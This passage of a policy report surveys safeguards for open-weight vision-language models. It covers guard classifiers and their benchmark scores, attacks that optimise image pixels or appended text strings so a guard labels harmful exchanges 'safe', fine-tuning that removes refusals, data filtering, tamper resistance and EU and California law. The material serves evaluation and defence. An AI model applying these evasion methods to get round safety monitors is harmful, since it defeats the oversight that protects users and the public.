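The newer test gives every hazard category equal weight, which could explain part of the difference. But weighting the 2024 category scores equally still produces an F1 of about 88%, far above the roughly 30% implied by the newer test. The newer test set must have been much harder or quite different.

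Independent tests are closer to the lower figures. Röttger and colleagues had people label 4,000 answers, and Llama Guard 3 Vision caught only 20% of those labelled unsafe. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared many guards on public test sets. The averages below are F1 scores and leave out two sets that appear to contain only images. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored zero on both, but Meta says it isn't meant to classify images alone.

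| Guard | Requests with pictures (3 sets) | Answers about pictures (2 sets) | Text only (4 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 42.0% | 37.3% | 71.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.7% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| SafeAtlas Guard 8B | 87.6% | 77.7% | 83.7% |

Wang and colleagues built SafeAtlas Guard, so they had an interest in it ranking well. Different definitions of harm also lower the other guards' scores. An answer that breaks one test set's rules may be acceptable under Meta's 13 categories, which is why Meta omits competing guards from its own comparisons. Still, both Llama Guards did much better on text than on images, which is a poor result for a guard built to process images.

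### Attacks on the guard itself

Anyone can download Llama Guard 3 Vision and use its gradients to look for inputs it mislabels. Chi and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful conversations with images and 100 without. They optimised either the image's pixels or a string of text to make the guard output "safe".

| Attack | Harmful requests labelled safe | Harmful answers labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
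| Image, unaltered | 21% | 6% |
| Image, small changes to pixels | 70% | 22% |
| Image, unlimited changes | 82% | 27% |
| Text, unaltered | 4% | 16% |
| Text, string added to the request | 72% | 30% |
| Text, string added to the answer | Not applicable | 75% |

Input filtering mostly failed under attack. Output filtering held up better because the guard relied mainly on the answer, which the attacker doesn't write. The 75% in the last row would be hard to reach against a real product, because the attacker would have to make the main model end its answer with the right string.

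Chi and colleagues recommend filtering both requests and answers. A harmful exchange then gets through only if the guard misses both, so the image attacks in their test would have succeeded at most 27% of the time. The image would also have to get the main model to comply, which their test didn't require. They consider their results a reasonable upper bound for practical situations, but a stronger optimisation method could produce attacks that succeed more often.

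Attackers may also want the opposite error, in which the guard flags safe conversations. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) develops such an attack and tests it on four guards, including Llama Guard 3 Vision. Chi and colleagues had dismissed the idea, saying it didn't seem useful, but someone could use it to disrupt a service, for instance by spreading pictures that cause the service to reject its customers' ordinary requests.

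### Shieldstral and policies in ordinary language

Mistral released its own image-reading guard, Shieldstral, in August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters and no fixed list of hazards. A deployer writes a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and supplies the text, picture or both. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that the same content can be fine in a tool for cyber security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform.

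The guard's score is

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no". If z_yes is higher by 1, s is about 0.73. By default, a score above 0.5 counts as a violation, but a deployer can choose a stricter or looser threshold.

In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained the guard model to answer the specific question asked instead of flagging anything unpleasant. They had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one, then trained Shieldstral on questions about both rules. For example, a text about a kidnapping should get a "yes" for kidnapping and a "no" for physical violence. On a separate test of this skill, Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3%. The published examples are all text, so they don't show how well it follows an unfamiliar rule about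 pictures.

Only 4.5 million of Shieldstral's 54.1 million training examples include images. Calvi and colleagues still report an average F1 of 83.8% on three image tests. Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, lists Llama Guard 4's scores on the same tests as 59.9%, 30.8% and 21.9%. But two of these tests contain only images, for which Llama Guard is poorly suited, and none measures how well Shieldstral labels a model's answers to questions about pictures. That task was Llama Guard 3 Vision's strongest in Meta's own test and is probably the most useful one for a deployer of Pixtral.

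Mistral warns that disguised text can make Shieldstral less reliable. The main text of the technical report describes no test with optimised images. Mistral built Shieldstral on Ministral 3 3B and fine-tuned only the language model, so the guard and the Ministral model may well share an image encoder. If they do, an image that makes the encoder produce misleading vectors would mislead both models, which is a particular reason to test Shieldstral with optimised images.

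### Alibaba's guard for text

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard covers only text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes models with up to 8 billion parameters that support 119 languages and dialects. They add a third label, "controversial", for content that some products would allow and others would not. One version checks an answer while the main model is still writing it, so a service can stop a harmful answer partway through.

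Qwen3Guard can label the text that a Qwen-VL model produces, but it can't detect that a harmless-looking question refers to a dangerous object in a picture. Alibaba appears not to have published a guard for images since Qwen3Guard. Other researchers have built image guards on Alibaba's models, including SafeAtlas Guard and one with the potentially confusing name Qwen-Guard.

### Do guards catch what refusals miss?

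A guard with 90% recall can remove less than 90% of a product's harmful answers if it mainly flags obvious requests that the model would have refused anyway.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested text guards on harmful requests that a model had answered. Llama Guard 3 8B, a text-only relative of the vision guard, caught about 5% of 105 such requests. Retraining it on harmful examples raised this to 99%, but it then flagged 38% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. The best-balanced version caught 90% and flagged 0.8% of those harmless prompts, but it flagged 13% of the XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are harmless.

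Because of this overlap, a guard helps more when a model has lost its refusals than when it still refuses well. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 20. A guard that filters inputs blocks 76 of the 80 requests the model would refuse, but only one of the 20 it would answer. With the refusals intact, the guard reduces the number of harmful answers from 20 to 19. If fine-tuning then removes every refusal, the guard reduces the number from 100 to 23, which makes up for most of the lost refusals.

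Tests with images also show that guards can fail to stop many attacks. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) reports tests of a jailbreak on Qwen3-VL 8B with and without GuardReasoner-VL, an open guard that reasons before it gives a label. The average success rate fell from 52.7% to 48.9% with the smaller version of the guard and to 43.5% with the larger one. OpenAI's moderation service made no difference. The researchers designed the attack themselves, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary misuse.

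*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement with a guard that chooses between allowing, warning, asking for verification and refusing. If a user photographs a burning corridor and asks for the elevator, the guard calls for a warning and safe directions instead of a refusal. It reduced the success rate of MM-SafetyBench's attacks from 40.8% to 25.3%.

### Who runs a guard?

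The main limit of relying on guard models for an open-weight release is that someone can download the main model and leave the guard out, which even a perfect guard can't prevent.

The best argument for guard models is that most people probably use these models through products, where the deployer decides whether to run a guard and the user can't remove it. A guard in a homework app protects the child using it even if somebody else has an unguarded copy of the model at home. Some large companies filter their products. For example, according to C# Corner's *Mistral AI Launches API for Better Content Control and Safety*, Mistral uses its text moderation service in its own chatbot, Le Chat.

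Access through a company's servers doesn't guarantee effective filtering. Enkrypt AI tested the Pixtral models through Mistral's and Amazon's platforms, and 68% of its prompts produced harmful content. Companies that build products on such platforms may have to add their own guard model.

Download counts give only a rough idea of how many deployers use a guard model. A June 2026 copy of Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision* page showed 6,121 downloads in a month, and none of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face offered the guard. One of those downloads could protect a product with millions of users, while many others could come from researchers, so the count can't show what share of deployers use it.

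Guard models also have practical limits. Llama Guard 3 Vision is as large as the smaller model it was built to protect, accepts only one image and works best in English. Shieldstral fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, but deployers must run it themselves because Mistral doesn't offer it as a hosted service, according to the company's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*.

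Llama Guard 3 Vision and Llama 3.2 Vision share a licence that withholds rights to image-reading models from companies based in the European Union. Mistral released Pixtral without moderation in September 2024 and Shieldstral almost two years later. In between, a French company that wanted an image-reading guard for Pixtral apparently had no licence to use Meta's and had to find one from another developer or build its own.

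## How could a release be tested for modification, and who requires it?

Refusal training and guard models do not restrain someone who has the weights and wants to misuse them, so before publishing a model, a developer needs to know what it could do without these safeguards. To find out, the developer can retrain the model as a skilled attacker would, test it on dangerous tasks, and compare its capabilities with what people can already get elsewhere.

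OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a pair of text models, for modification before publishing it in August 2025. The documents for Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen-VL and Pixtral describe no such test.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate the attack, the researchers retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models using OpenAI's own training methods.

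They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on these fell to nearly 0%, while its general abilities stayed about the same. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyber security. They trained the biology version on specialist material and to search the web more effectively, and they trained the cyber version on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

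One biology test shows why the retraining was necessary. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%.

The team compared the retrained model with OpenAI's closed model o3, in a version that didn't refuse biology questions, and with three open-weight models.

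| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge, the kind experts rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better, even before retraining |

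Retraining made little difference on cyber security tasks. The original model had never refused them, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that OpenAI used these results to answer. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that even OpenAI's own retraining had not done so. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, OpenAI found another open-weight model that already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

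### How strong that evidence is

The comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to other open-weight models, because Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss. They acknowledge that this underestimates what the other models could do in the worst case.

The result is also less reassuring because the training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and the team didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A later attacker could improve on all three.

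The tests were also too small to detect modest differences. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested the models on 101 virology questions, among others. A score near 40% on that many questions has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so finding no clear difference between two models is weak evidence that they are equally capable.

Still, tests on modified versions provide much better evidence than a refusal rate, but developers rarely reported them. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. They found a report of such tests only for gpt-oss. The other developers may have run them without mentioning it.

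### Adding images to the test

Because gpt-oss can't read images, OpenAI's study didn't measure what images would add. The virology test originally included laboratory photographs, but SecureBio and OpenAI used only the questions that didn't need them. The developer of a vision-language model could also use the questions that do.

A suitable test would compare at least three versions of the model: the one the developer intends to publish, a copy retrained to stop refusing, and a copy that has also been trained on the dangerous subject, with pictures in the training data. Each version would answer the same questions twice, once with a photograph and once with a specialist's written description of it. The scores below are invented.

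| Version of the model | Correct with a description | Correct with a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 6% | 5% |
| Refusals removed | 24% | 21% |
| Refusals removed and trained on the subject | 31% | 43% |

In this example, removing the released model's refusals reveals that it already contained a fair amount of knowledge, though it seemed harmless before. Images appear to add nothing until the model is also trained on the subject, after which it scores 12 points higher with photographs than with descriptions. A developer that retrained the model only on text could miss this.

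Equal scores in the two columns wouldn't show that image input is harmless, either. If the model does as well with the photograph as with a specialist's description, a novice who can't write that description no longer needs the specialist.

The developer would then estimate the marginal risk. Suppose the best downloadable rival, tested with photographs, scores 36% as published and 42% after the same retraining. The new model's 43% is 7 points above the first figure but only 1 point above the second. The second comparison is fairer because an attacker could retrain the rival too. The developer should also measure how well people do with textbooks and a search engine, since a model that only matches them adds little risk.

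Someone might also modify a model without retraining it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists changes of this kind that a developer should consider, such as editing the weights, compressing the model or merging it with another. For a vision-language model, the list should also include replacing the image encoder or taking its output from a different layer.

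The AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI jointly proposed the framework, which recommends retesting whenever the training data, architecture or tools change materially. Adding an image encoder to a text model changes its architecture, so under this standard Meta could not have relied on its text-only studies of Llama 3.1 to judge cyber risk in Llama 3.2 Vision.

Tse and colleagues recommend simplified evaluation for releases well below the best closed models, standard tests for releases that match them, and outside audits for releases that exceed them. Pixtral 12B would probably have needed only simplified evaluation. That would have been harder to justify for the largest Qwen2-VL model, which Alibaba likened to leading closed models.

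Even a small company should be able to afford a modest version of the test. Meta's entire post-training of the 11B Llama 3.2 Vision model took 1,120 H100 chip-hours, which would cost several thousand dollars at a few dollars an hour. Writing good questions and paying specialists to check the answers would probably cost more.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If the test shows that retraining makes a model dangerous, the developer can withhold the weights or try to build a model that gains less from retraining. The most promising method so far is to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, which leaves less knowledge for an attacker to recover.

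O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without most texts related to biological threats. A keyword list identified suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier reviewed some of them before removal. The strictest filter discarded 8–9% of all documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model, and the models trained on filtered data did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

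The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to such threats. After 10,000 training steps, the filtered models still did much worse on questions about biological threats than the model trained on unfiltered data. Earlier defences, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, which matters for honest companies that adapt a model.

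Filtering doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous passage in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a second defence that disrupts how a model processes harmful text, largely prevented this. But every defence failed against fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a large obstacle, since it took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. O'Brien and colleagues argue that obtaining good training data would be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing. They point out that their biology dataset came from a project that spent more than $200,000 making its datasets and tests. Their argument is plausible for a lone amateur, but less so for a well-funded group with its own biologists.

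OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict these results, but it is weak evidence against more thorough filtering. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. Half of a large dataset may still teach a model most of what the full dataset would.

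Filtering works less well against tendencies such as toxic language, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect don't depend on precise facts from a small set of documents. Filtering could therefore make a vision-language model less useful for weapons work but would do little to stop the model from mocking a person in a photograph.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Other researchers try to protect a finished model. Tamper-resistant training adjusts the weights so that later attempts to teach the model harmful behaviour work poorly. Unlearning is meant to erase particular knowledge from it.

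These defences usually perform better in their developers' tests than in tests by other researchers. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim resistance to thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading unlearning methods. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two prominent defences were designed only against fine-tuning, although an attacker can also edit the weights directly.

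Inconsistent testing makes it difficult to identify the best defence. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight language models, some with added defences. A shared benchmark should at least make it harder for inventors to test a defence only against attacks it can withstand.

All of these experiments used text models, and there appears to be no published test of such a defence on image input, so the results may not carry over. A keyword filter can't detect dangerous content in a diagram or a scanned page, and the caption may not mention it. A developer could also filter the text carefully and then reintroduce the same knowledge while training the model on images. Meta trained Llama 3.2 Vision on 6 billion image-text pairs, and checking a collection of that size would be a large task.

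Training a language model to process images is also a form of fine-tuning. It might weaken a defence that the developer added to the text model, as it weakened refusals in LLaVA. The developer would have to retest the defence after adding vision, using attacks that include images.

### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights argue, with good evidence, that outsiders can find problems that developers miss. Researchers discovered that reading LLaVA's image encoder at a different layer weakens the model's refusals, an experiment that requires access to its internals. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study them in the same way.

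The usual reply is that this scrutiny comes too late to fix the copies people already have. Tse and colleagues suggest giving approved researchers access before the public release, which would preserve much of the benefit. However, this would exclude some independent researchers and let the developer choose who examines the model.

Open weights also support competition and local control. In July 2026, 25 companies, investors and foundations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking American lawmakers not to impose premature limits, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. The signatories argued that a ban would drive innovation abroad. Many of them profit from open models or the chips that run them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which mainly sell access to closed models, did not sign.

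The argument that a release adds little risk has better evidence behind it than the letter does. Withholding a model has little benefit if misusers can easily get an equally dangerous one, and OpenAI's study found that a retrained gpt-oss was only slightly more capable in biology than open-weight models already available.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that the baseline for this comparison keeps changing and that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight. SecureBio ran some of the tests, but OpenAI chose the standard and judged whether the model met it. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

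### The case for caution

One of the better arguments for caution is that the baseline moves with each release, so small increases can add up. Suppose the best available model scores 20% on a dangerous task and each new release scores 3 points higher than the last. Every developer can truthfully call its own addition small, but after ten releases the best model scores 50%. Tests with a margin of error of 10 points might not detect any single increase.

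Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A developer could set a maximum score before testing and withhold any model that exceeds it, whatever its rivals can do. Such a limit answers the objection only if other developers adopt similar ones. A company that stops alone gives up customers, and its competitors keep raising the baseline.

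A release cannot be reversed, which is a reason to set that limit low. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They recommend suspending a release that crosses certain "red lines" and staging the release of models whose risks are serious but tolerable.

The framework's example is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then more people received access through a hosted service. Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is a company's favourable account of its own release. But the approach is sensible, since problems found during the hosted stage can still be fixed.

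The clearest evidence that people misuse modified open weights comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows that determined users will adapt a public model for a serious crime, but not how often people misuse models that only write text about images. Supporters of openness can fairly ask for evidence of how common that misuse is before accepting a ban.

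The two sides of the dispute partly agree on testing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* aims to increase the number of open releases. It proposes that leading American companies regularly publish capable models in return for limited protection from antitrust law, but it would require each model to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

### What European law requires

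The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission, a model normally qualifies if training it took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Vision-language models generate text, so they meet the second condition.

The Act exempts some open-source models from part of these rules. To qualify, a model must have a free and open-source licence, its provider must not charge for it, and its architecture, parameters and usage information must be public (CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). Exempt providers don't have to give technical documentation to companies that build on the model, or to the authorities on request (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*).

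Pixtral's Apache 2.0 licence should meet the first condition. Llama 3.2's licence probably doesn't, because it forbids some uses and excludes companies based in the EU.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing. This is the closest thing to a legal requirement for the test described above, but adversarial testing doesn't necessarily include retraining.

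The table helps show which models this covers by estimating the number of tokens at which each would reach the two thresholds. It uses the common rule of thumb that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes.

| Model | 10²³ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 1.4 trillion tokens | 139 trillion tokens |
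| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.2 trillion | 23 trillion |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 0.2 trillion | 19 trillion |
| Muse Spark Open, 816B | 0.02 trillion | 2 trillion |

Pixtral almost certainly falls below the systemic-risk threshold. Muse Spark Open could easily exceed it, although the last row assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, and many large models don't. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model with better training data may be more capable than a larger one.

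The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who modify a model will become providers, and so have duties, only in exceptional circumstances. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the original figure is unavailable, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

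Safety removal would almost never meet this test. Meta's post-training of the 11B Llama model took 0.46% of the vision model's training hours, so someone modifying the model would need at least 70 times that much computing to reach the one-third threshold. The rule saves thousands of harmless fine-tuners from paperwork, but it also leaves most people who remove safeguards outside the provider rules. Other laws may still apply to what they do.

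The guidelines are not binding, though CADE notes that the EU's AI Office will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines also encourage providers to follow the voluntary Code of Practice.

### California's threshold

American state law is even less likely to cover the models from 2024. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the same rule of thumb, Llama 3.2 Vision 90B would have needed about 185 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold. An 816-billion-parameter model would need only about 20 trillion if it used all its parameters for every token, so the law could apply to Meta's newest release.
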